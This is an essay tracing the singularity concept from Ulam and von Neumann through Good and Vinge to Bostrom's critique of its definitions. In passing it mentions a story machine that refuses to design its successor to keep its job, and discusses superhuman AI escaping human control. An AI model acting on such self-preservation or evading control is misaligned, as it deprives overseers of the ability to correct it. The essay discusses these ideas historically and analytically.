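# Vernor Vinge's Technological Singularity and the Objections to Its Definition

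## Where the idea came from before 1993

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology creates minds more intelligent than any human, after which existing models of the future no longer apply. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name in the early 1980s and its best-known statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). A person with a computer wired into the brain would count as a superhuman intelligence if the combination far exceeded human intellectual ability, and a computer network together with its users might also count.

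Many people now use "singularity" to mean something rather different, a point on an exponential curve of technological progress beyond which nobody can imagine the future. That definition makes it hard to tell apart superhuman minds, runaway acceleration and unpredictability, ideas with mostly separate origins. The idea of acceleration goes back to a conversation no later than the 1950s, and the idea of superhuman minds to a statistician's 1965 paper. The idea of an unknowable future came largely from Vinge's own difficulties as a fiction writer.

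### The borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or grows without bound. A simple example is 1/x at x = 0. When x is 0.1 the function equals 10, when x is 0.001 it equals 1,000, and as x shrinks towards zero it grows past any finite number. At zero the function has no value, rather than an unknown one, because division by zero is undefined.

Physicists adopted the word for places where a theory's equations behave in this way. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has such a place at the centre of a black hole. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, gravity must squeeze the black hole's whole mass into an infinitesimal volume, whose pull at close range then approaches infinity. Most physicists take the infinity as a limit of general relativity, a sign that the theory has broken down and that a better one would give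 a finite answer.

An event horizon, which is easily confused with a singularity, is the surface around a black hole from inside which no light can escape, so an outside observer cannot see past it. General relativity still works there, and a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special while crossing it. The theory fails only at the singularity. Applied to history, a singularity would be a date at which people's present ideas about how the world works stop being true, while an event horizon would be a date past which people today cannot see, even though those ideas might still be true beyond it.

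The popular definition also depends on exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate. Take a town of 1,000 people that grows by 7 per cent a year. It needs a little over ten years to reach 2,000, the same time again to reach 4,000, and the same again to reach 8,000. This interval is the doubling time. For a yearly growth rate r it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + r), and since the size of the town does not appear in the formula, the doubling time never changes however large the town becomes. (Growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking is called hyperbolic, and it behaves quite differently.)

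### Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who did early work on game theory and electronic computing, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial for the American Mathematical Society, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) made the earliest known use of "singularity" for a turn in human history. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

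The memorial contains nothing more on the subject. Ulam does not date the conversation, put the sentence in quotation marks, or make clear which of the two men chose the word. In a letter of 30 December 1957 to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as "written in haste" to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording.

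Just before this, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and quotes him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The subject is therefore a change in what human beings do and care about. There is nothing here about machines that think better than people, which is a little surprising because von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata and on the workings of the nervous system, as Ulam describes later in the same memorial. Ulam does not record von Neumann ever connecting that work with the singularity.

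"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis, which Ulam and von Neumann, both mathematicians, would have known. It means a point where a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any distance of the point, however small. A page later Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", a method for extending a function from a region where it is known to one where it is not. This method cannot assign a value at an essential singularity. The two phrases may be connected, the idea being that history cannot be extended through such a point. But Ulam does not link them, and he may only have liked the sound of the words.

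Vinge read the sentence in two ways. In 1993 he observed that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress rather than the creation of superhuman intellect, which Vinge considered the essence of the matter. That reading seems right. In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he added that von Neumann expected progress to make the situation "unknowable", much as Vinge did. But Ulam writes only that human affairs could not *continue*. He doesn't mention knowledge, and people can often foresee what will replace a way of life that cannot continue. Villagers who watch a dam going up below their valley know that farming there will end and that a lake will take its place.

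### Good's intelligence explosion

The superhuman minds come from I. J. Good, a British statistician then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He gave the talks behind his paper in 1962 and 1963. Most of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, concerns the brain, memory and meaning, since Good thought that the first such machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network and would learn rather as a child does. The argument that made the paper famous takes up a few sentences:

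1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

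Step 3 is stronger than it may look. If people managed to design the first machine, and the machine is a better designer than people are, then it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. But this supports only one improvement. An explosion requires each new machine to be able to design a better one, and Good gives no reason to expect this, writing only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also doesn't say how fast the process would be, and his five steps would allow it to take a century.

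Good considered some objections. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could have ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no calculation for this estimate, though his argument needs something like it, because engineers might otherwise reach the human level and stay there for a long time. Another objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

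Good wrote about superhuman minds, and he mentioned but did not develop the idea that the future after them is unknowable. He made some very broad forecasts about the world after the intelligence explosion. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he valued an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that this value might be positive or negative, since the machine might make humanity redundant rather than give it a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Yet he declined to guess what design principles the later machines would devise, and he wrote in his conclusions that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". When Vinge quoted the same conclusions in 1993, he stopped just before that sentence, then remarked that Good had captured the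 essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences.

Good also wrote in the conclusions that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

### Vinge's stories and the 1983 column

Vinge was born in Wisconsin in 1944. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, he was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write full-time. He won five Hugo Awards for his science fiction, three for novels and two for novellas. He died on 20 March 2024.

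Vinge came to the idea of superhuman intelligence in 1962, when, as a high school senior, he wanted to write a story about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls explaining the whole plot to his younger sister, who found it dull except for the part about the chimpanzee, an experimental animal in the story. So he wrote about the chimpanzee and kept the human hero for later. The magazine *Analog* published the result, "Bookworm, Run!", in March 1966.

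The chimpanzee, Norman, has a computer that works as part of his mind. This is intelligence amplification, the raising of an existing mind's ability, whereas Good had imagined a separate machine. Vinge later credited Good, the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby with putting such ideas into circulation. By mistake, nobody has cut the link between Norman's computer and the one that holds all the United States government's files. He learns everything in them, breaks out of the most secure base in the country, uncovers a Soviet spy ring on a hunch, and collapses only when he gets too far from his computer.

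The general who recaptures him wants the research stopped. He argues that nobody should try it on a human being, because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". He thinks it is worse than the other great invention in the story, a cheap fusion power pack, because the pack only changed the world, whereas this means an increased capacity for invention. His reasoning is close to the second and third steps of Good's argument, though Vinge began the story before Good's paper was published. At the end of the story, the general learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog, concludes that he must get there first, and reflects that the world will soon be "unimaginably different".

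Vinge never wrote the sequel about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, but John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

Campbell objected that a writer cannot convincingly supply the thoughts of a character far cleverer than the writer. Vinge turned this into a claim about forecasting. He writes that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". In his example, Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. Vinge's claim is much larger than Campbell's, since someone who can't write a chess champion's thoughts can still predict that the champion will win.

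"True Names", a novella that Dell published in 1981, comes closer to the idea of the singularity. Its hackers meet in a shared virtual world, and two of them briefly become much more than human by drawing on the computing power of the whole network. Their opponent turns out to be a program, which hides the fact that it thinks too slowly to hold a conversation. In 1993 Vinge was still citing the novella to illustrate how a human-equivalent mind might run, more slowly, on hardware weaker than a brain.

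Vinge told *Locus* that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, where it struck him that things would be very different very soon after even a human-equivalent intelligence arrived. He explained that the creative impetus would no longer be human, so the outcome would be "in some sense unknowable". He followed this with a short column in the January 1983 issue of the popular science magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has no earlier citation for "singularity" in this sense.

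Vinge wrote in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then have reached a kind of singularity, which he thought as "impenetrable" as the tangled space-time in the middle of a black hole, and people would no longer be able to understand the world. He refers to the centre of the black hole, where theory fails, but "impenetrable" better describes the horizon, which only blocks the view. In a note that he later attached to "Bookworm, Run!", he stayed closer to the mathematical meaning and described a place "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", which leaves some hope of finding those models.

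In *Omni*, Vinge mostly drew consequences for his own trade, science fiction. He thought that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. In this passage he discusses the creation of greater minds and its effect on what humans can understand, but doesn't mention a curve or a rate of progress. Ten years later, he opened a talk for NASA with accelerating progress, the subject von Neumann had discussed earlier.

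## What Vinge's 1993 essay argues

Vinge gave that talk on 30 March 1993 at VISION-21, a two-day symposium in Westlake, Ohio, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organisers wanted speculative ideas about the distant future and invited four keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two different fields. One was Vinge, and another was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had also proposed ways to use tethers for transport in orbit. The catalogue record, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), gives the subject as the science and technology that people would need to explore space over the next thousand years, but Vinge's abstract predicted that the human era would end in little more than thirty years.

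Most of the argument comes early in the essay and runs roughly like this:

1. Technology could create greater-than-human intelligence by several routes, most of which depend on better computer hardware.
2. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades.
3. Therefore greater-than-human intelligence will probably arrive within about thirty years.
4. Such intelligence would make progress much faster, and this progress would include the creation of still more intelligent minds in still less time.
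5. The step from human thought to such minds resembles the step from natural selection to human thought, which was enormous.
6. Therefore, when such minds arrive, people will have to discard their existing models of the future. This is the Singularity.
7. Every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage, so neither laws nor fear will stop people from making the next one.
8. Therefore, if the Singularity can happen, it will.

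Vinge does not number these steps, and he is more confident of some than of others. He writes "I believe" about the date and "there seems no reason why" progress would not include making better minds, but he states the last step without qualification.

### Four routes and a date

Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He notes that most of the controversy about computers had been over whether a machine could equal a human being. If it could, he has little doubt that somebody would build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He gives no reason for this, whereas Good had at least guessed at the cost of the same step.

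Vinge treats the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. If, for illustration, each of the four routes had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. But the routes are not independent. Vinge himself says that all except the biological one depend largely on better hardware. He added in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), in comments written in 2003 for a reprint, that the biological route also depends on it indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four might fail together.

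Vinge also bases his date largely on hardware, which he writes had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for some decades. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. Because anyone can keep renewing a forecast of "thirty years from now", Vinge gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable.

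Vinge does not show how he got from the curve to these years. The closest he comes to a calculation is his account of a workshop that the computer manufacturer Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most of the participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. That is close to Vinge's range, but it is an estimate for hardware alone. Vinge thought that the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. His range leaves little room for such a delay, although a network or an interface might produce superhuman intelligence without it.

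### From faster thought to discarded models

Vinge argues for a break with the past mostly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world. If a climate turns cold, the animals with thin fur die, and after many generations the species has thicker fur. In Vinge's phrase, the world "acts as its own simulator". People can run the trial in their heads instead, and someone thinking about the cold can come up with a coat in an afternoon. Vinge says this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argues that a machine running such simulations at much higher speeds would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

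The analogy shows that a new way of solving problems can speed things up enormously, but it is less clear that it supports Vinge's claim about the next step. Humans solve problems by a different method from natural selection, rather than a faster version of it. But Vinge describes the next step as the same kind of simulation at a higher speed, which might only produce more of what people already do, sooner.

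In the symposium's panel discussion, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. According to the transcript NASA published, Vinge replied that one might have to weaken the word "design". Nobody could do it if designing meant understanding the product as well as one understands a cabinet one has built. But the builders of the largest computer systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions, watching what worked and doing more of it, without entirely understanding the steps. He added that parents don't understand their children either. In the essay, he similarly expects the event itself to surprise even the researchers. He imagines them protesting that all their previous models were catatonic and that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

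Vinge thinks it fair to call the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also describes the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" that might happen almost instantly. The word "exponential" appears nowhere else in the essay, and here it describes how the change would look from the human point of view. Vinge does not define the Singularity by a curve, and he uses the one curve he relies on, that of computer hardware, only to estimate when the Singularity will happen.

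Vinge writes that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it there would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. The order of his argument fits this view. He first uses "this event" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, then discusses its consequences, starting with faster progress.

Vinge is not perfectly consistent, though. Later in the essay he calls the "intellectual runaway", something like Good's intelligence explosion, the essence of the Singularity. A superhuman mind that could not improve on itself would satisfy the earlier statement but not this one. Both statements concern minds rather than technology in general, but the later one reintroduces speed. How much speed he required is unclear. In his 2003 comments, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few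 hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He counted both as ways the Singularity might come, so his definition can hardly require the transition to happen in the blink of an eye.

Vinge did not mention a curve in his later explanations of the word either. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, explained that the analogy with mathematics did not require anything to become infinite, only a place where the rules profoundly change. By the analogy with physics he meant that what follows the Singularity is "intrinsically less knowable" than what followed earlier advances. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, defined the event as people creating, or becoming, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. He said that events after it are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.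 This is a stronger claim than the one he made in 2005, because events can be less knowable than those that followed earlier advances without being unimaginable.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge introduces two kinds of superhuman mind in a parenthesis, while arguing that confining such a mind would be impractical. One kind, weak superhumanity, is a humanlike mind that runs faster than ours. At a million times human speed, it would experience a thousand years of thought in about nine hours. Vinge guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own. This is probably because, as he says near the end of the essay, a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years.

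A strongly superhuman mind would be better than a human mind in kind. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like, so he used a dog to explain the difference. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. Presumably it would not, since the dog would be thinking dog thoughts the whole time. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, omits this remark. The omission is unfortunate because the remark helps to show that the difference lies in a mind's wiring rather than its speed.

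Moravec thought the distinction mattered much less. When Landis asked the panel why machines would become smarter than people and not merely faster, Moravec replied that machines that are like people but faster are smarter. He argued that a person with enough paper and sharp pencils can work through almost any problem but has limited time, and a faster mind can solve a bigger problem in the same time. Myron Krueger, a virtual reality pioneer also on the panel, observed that people already describe intelligence in terms of speed, as when they call somebody a quick study. NASA's transcript of this exchange has no reply from Vinge.

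Moravec seems right about problems for which the thinker already has a method, such as long multiplication. But a dog has no method for algebra and would not find one with more time. The disagreement is then about whether there are subjects that people cannot grasp at any speed, as dogs cannot grasp algebra. The dog example does not settle this, because people, unlike dogs, write down what they find and have kept inventing new methods for thousands of years. A human-like mind that ran a million times faster could presumably do the same.

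This affects the main argument because the analogy with evolution supports only a prediction of greater speed, while Vinge believed that thinking about strong superhumanity would give the best guesses about the world after the Singularity. By his own example, speed alone would not produce strong superhumanity. His argument also depends on fast minds finding out how to build better ones, as Good had supposed they would.

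### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought that people who spoke of creating superhuman minds usually had an AI project in mind and overlooked intelligence amplification, which he had imagined for the chimpanzee in "Bookworm, Run!" He considered amplification "a much easier road" to superhumanity because it builds on human beings, for whom evolution has already solved the hardest development problems. An AI project must first find out what people are and then build machines that are all of that. He also argued that amplification was already happening, mostly unrecognised by its developers, since every improvement in finding and sharing information adds something to natural intelligence. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score in any written intelligence test.

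The team in this example, which gets top marks in every test, is arguably more intelligent than any unaided human, yet nobody thinks the Singularity had happened by 1993. Vinge does not discuss this difficulty. He must have had a higher threshold in mind, but he says only that users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent" once the interface is close enough. If amplification proceeds by small improvements, there may be no particular day when anyone crosses that threshold.

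Vinge proposed a list of projects. Some were modest, such as portable access to networks, programs that combine an artist's judgement with a machine's graphics, and chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. (In 2003 he noted that the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov had since developed matches between computer-assisted players, and that Good had already proposed such teams in 1965.) Other projects would connect computers directly to the brain. A link carrying only 100 bits per second into the brain would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to work through menus. Plugging into the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a link to a fully developed brain without using up its existing paths looked harder still, so Vinge suggested experiments giving animal embryos access to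 simulated neural structures while their brains developed. He believed the Internet was progressing faster than anything else on the list and might bring about the Singularity first.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change themselves, but he ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates a rather sinister elite. Vinge also worried that humans, after millions of years of evolution, see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be much kinder than one that began with "fang and talon".

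### Why Vinge thought it unavoidable

Vinge also uses competition to argue that nobody can prevent the Singularity. He writes that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that somebody else will get them first. He thinks progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it".

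If one of two rival states holds back, the other gains by going ahead, and if one goes ahead, the other has to follow or fall behind. So both go ahead, even if both would prefer that neither did. This reasoning works well for small steps, such as a better program for designing aircraft, since each step is useful and none is obviously fatal. It works less well for the last step, because if the winner would lose control of what it had built, as Vinge expected, being first is not much of an advantage, and frightened governments would have good reason to stop. His best reply may be that nobody would know which step was the last. He doesn't discuss whether states could agree on a halt and check that the others kept to it.

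Vinge wrote that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions for the Singularity, just as small things start even the largest avalanche. He added that it may not be clear what the right nudge would be.

### How it might fail to happen

Vinge takes the possibility that the Singularity will not happen more seriously than his abstract suggests. He mentions the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematical insight is not a computation, and the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them. Vinge writes that if either critique of machine thought is valid, people might never see a Singularity. This probably concedes too much, because Searle's argument allows for a machine that designs excellent machines without understanding anything. Both arguments also leave open intelligence amplification, which starts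 with a brain that already understands.

Vinge found another reason for doubt in estimates of the brain's computing power. At the Thinking Machines workshop, a minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of a human brain, or at most a thousand times less powerful. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the gap might be as much as ten orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a thousandfold gain would take about ten doublings, or fifteen years, while a gain of ten orders of magnitude would take about 33 doublings, or fifty years. With the larger gap, computers would match the brain in about 2042 instead of 2007, which is too late for Vinge's forecast but still a delay rather than a permanent barrier.

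Vinge adds a claim about design to argue that the Singularity might never happen, rather than only be delayed. Hardware becomes more complex as it improves, so further improvement depends on automating more of the design work. If people could not automate it, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. They would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought that people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be an end of progress. He compares it to the future that the molecular biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Stent himself had said that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections. Vinge does not consider, at least in this passage, a future in which ordinary progress continues.

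By 2003 Vinge thought he had missed the strongest objection. Even with enough hardware, people might be unable to organise the parts into a superhuman mind because the software would be too complex. He put this as a half-joking law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software (S) grows with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware (H), or S = k log₁₀ H. Each tenfold improvement in hardware adds k to S, so raising H from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles S, from 3k to 6k. Under this law, hardware could grow exponentially for decades while software improved by the same small amount each year.

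In the 2007 talk, Vinge described how such a failure might also hold back hardware. Large software projects would fail so badly that demand for more advanced chips would fall, and manufacturers would slow down without having reached any physical limit. He still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

### Describing the unknowable

Vinge says several times that people cannot know what comes after the Singularity. He reports that science-fiction writers had felt "an opaque wall across the future". He asks what will happen a month or two after the event and answers that he has only analogies. Yet he devotes a good deal of the essay to what might happen.

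Vinge writes that physical extinction is possible but may not be the scariest possibility. The new minds would still have work for devices about as intelligent as humans. Some of these devices might do nothing more than digital signal processing. Others might be very human-like, but with a one-sided dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today.

Vinge sees problems even in the most benign version of the Singularity. Immortality would be possible, but a mind would have to grow to live indefinitely, and it might eventually feel little fellowship with the person it once was. Strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at variable bandwidths, including rates far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Vinge concludes that the new era would not fit the usual frame of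 good and evil, which assumes isolated, unchanging minds connected only by slow links. He still expects some kind of ethics to apply. He suggests that there may be rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of their connection. He also likes a rule he recalls Good proposing, that we should treat our inferiors as we would want our superiors to treat us.

Vinge's description of the post-Singularity world is an ordinary forecast about general features, even though it contains no dates or particular events. He expects very fast networks, infers that minds will be able to share more than words, and concludes that the boundaries between them will blur. He speaks of "our best guesses" about that world, and one guess can be better than another only if people know something about the subject. He was therefore doing more than speculating in the essay, although in 2005 he introduced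 some similar remarks with the words "A tadpole speculates on wetlands management".

Perhaps Vinge had in mind a conflict with our basic concepts rather than a failure of forecasting. He writes that the problem with the Singularity is that it "contradicts some of our most deeply held notions of being", and that we begin to feel how strange the new era will be when we think about its features. On this reading, people would have to discard the model in which everybody has one separate and lasting self because they can foresee, at least roughly, the conditions under which it would be false. This makes it fairly clear what discarding a model means, but it requires some knowledge of the future.

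## Several definitions under one word

In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a critical discussion of Vinge's idea. He thought the thousands of earlier conversations about it had ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, says he invited 34 people, including himself, to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else interested continued the discussion on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits. Hanson also invited Good, Moravec and Stent, but none of them commented.

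Commentators defined the Singularity differently. The science-fiction writer David Brin described a phase shift to a more knowledgeable society. The Australian writer Damien Broderick called the event "the Spike", because the exponential curve of technology looks like one on a graph. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought Vinge was assuming that machines would seize control wherever people care about being in charge. These three comments are among the eight in a later reprint, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, defined the Singularity by runaway positive feedback.

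People who call a concept vague may be making different complaints. A word may have several meanings, as "bank" does, so that two people can accept the same sentence and believe different things. A word may have one meaning but no exact cutoff, as with "bald", since nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Or a claim may be clear but uninformative, like a forecast that there will be some weather tomorrow. Critics in 1998 made all of these complaints about the Singularity, and answering one does not answer the others.

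### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the complaint about several meanings most carefully. He observed that different authors, and sometimes the same author on different occasions, had used "the singularity" for at least three things:

- **Verticality:** a time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
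- **Unpredictability:** a time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims, but he could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If verticality and superintelligence proved true but unpredictability proved false, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had got wrong. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

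His wording of superintelligence is a little narrower than Vinge's, since it mentions only artificial intelligence and leaves out intelligence amplification.

Each of the three claims can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. Another commentator, Mitchell Porter, suggested arranging all the scenarios in such a grid, with an axis for every open question, and Vinge replied that almost every cell would have stories in it. A few cases are enough to compare three definitions of the singularity. Vinge's is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people must discard their existing models. The usual one is a point on an exponential curve beyond which nobody can imagine the future. The third requires only verticality. The cases with extremely fast progress assume that it grows at a very high but constant percentage rate, as the usual definition requires.

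| Case | Vinge's definition | Usual definition | Speed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman minds arrive, progress becomes extremely fast, and nobody could have imagined the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same happens, but people had foreseen the result in outline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machines improve by equal steps until they pass people, and nobody could have imagined the result | Yes | No | No |
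| Nanotechnology remakes industry extremely fast and in unimagined ways, without any superhuman mind | No | Yes | Yes |
| People merge into far more capable minds that no novelist could describe, while the economy grows at a modest, steady rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human beings alone keep up modest, steady growth for 300 years, and nobody at the start could have imagined the end | No | Yes | No |

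Each case has a different pattern of answers, and none of the three definitions implies either of the others. Two people who both expect "the singularity" could therefore expect very different futures.

Bostrom asks whether there would still have been a Singularity if people had foreseen the result. Vinge's reply settles part of the question, because he called verticality just a "plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He was less definite about prediction. He told Broderick that he had wanted the term to convey a prediction horizon, among other things, but a name can be misleading and still refer to the right event. The influenza pandemic of 1918 probably did not begin in Spain, but "Spanish flu" still refers to it. Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhumanity was the essence of the matter, so the best answer to Bostrom is probably that there would have been a Singularity and Vinge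 would have been wrong about its effects.

Suppose that machines far more intelligent than any human arrive, work as obedient consultants, and leave everyone's ideas about the future intact. Their arrival would meet the part of Vinge's definition that requires superhuman intelligence, but not the part that requires people to discard their old models. If only superhuman intelligence is essential, the discarding of models must be a prediction about the event rather than part of what makes it a Singularity.

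Anders Sandberg, who had also commented in 1998, describes a "linear singularity" in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Human intelligence stays the same while machine intelligence rises by a fixed amount each year. If people score 100 and machines score 10 but gain 2 points a year, the machines catch up after 45 years and then become superhuman without their progress ever speeding up. The change might still feel sudden, because people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it.

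Vinge and Bostrom discussed whether nanotechnology, the precise building of things from individual molecules, could produce a singularity without superintelligence. They agreed that it would not, but both gave reasons that concern speed. Bostrom thought the design problems would be so large that it would take several years before people made most things this way. Vinge thought tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off. He did not need this argument, because under his own definition there is no Singularity without superhuman minds, however fast the world changes. He had just called speed a side effect, but he still seems to have found it difficult to keep speed out of the concept.

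In a selection of fifteen posts from an email exchange by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan imagines human beings dissolving into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities while an economist observes only a modest increase in GNP. He notes that this would count as a singularity if the term meant only that science-fiction writers could no longer imagine stories beyond a certain level of progress.

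Modest growth over 300 years counts as a singularity under the usual definition because the definition depends on the observer. A Londoner of 1700 could hardly have imagined the London of 2000, but someone born in 1950 could do so easily. Michael Lorrey accepted this consequence on the list and described the singularity as the horizon of a person's vision, which is always in the future and nobody reaches.

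Vinge agreed that people who became superhuman would see the change as a horizon, but he preferred the word "singularity". He expected a difference about as large as the one between a chimpanzee and a human, too large for the ordinary flexibility of the human mind to absorb. He also thought "horizon" suggested that the same person would arrive on the other side. He compared this to calling a child an enhanced four-cell embryo, which he thought understated the change. By his definition, the date of the Singularity would be the same for every observer, although people could still disagree about how strange it was.

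### Longer lists of meanings

By 1998 Sandberg had made his own list, which Broderick quoted in his comment. The first variety is the transcension, in which people change through augmentation or uploading (copying a mind into a computer) into something completely different and unknowable. The second is the inflexion point, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The third is the prediction horizon, a date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

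The prediction horizon is a limit on what people can know about the future. It is easy to confuse with the transcension, which is a change in human nature, because both leave people ignorant of what comes next. But a long war might create a prediction horizon without changing human nature.

The inflexion point differs most from the other definitions. It is a point on the S-shaped curve of logistic growth, in which a quantity X approaches a ceiling K at the rate r(K − X)X. If K is 100, X grows at 900r when it is 10, at 2,500r when it is 50, and at 900r when it is 90. Growth is fastest exactly halfway to the ceiling. Someone living at that moment would see the fastest change in history, followed by a long slowdown, which is nearly the opposite of what most people expect from a singularity. This definition also requires no superhuman minds and no failure of prediction.

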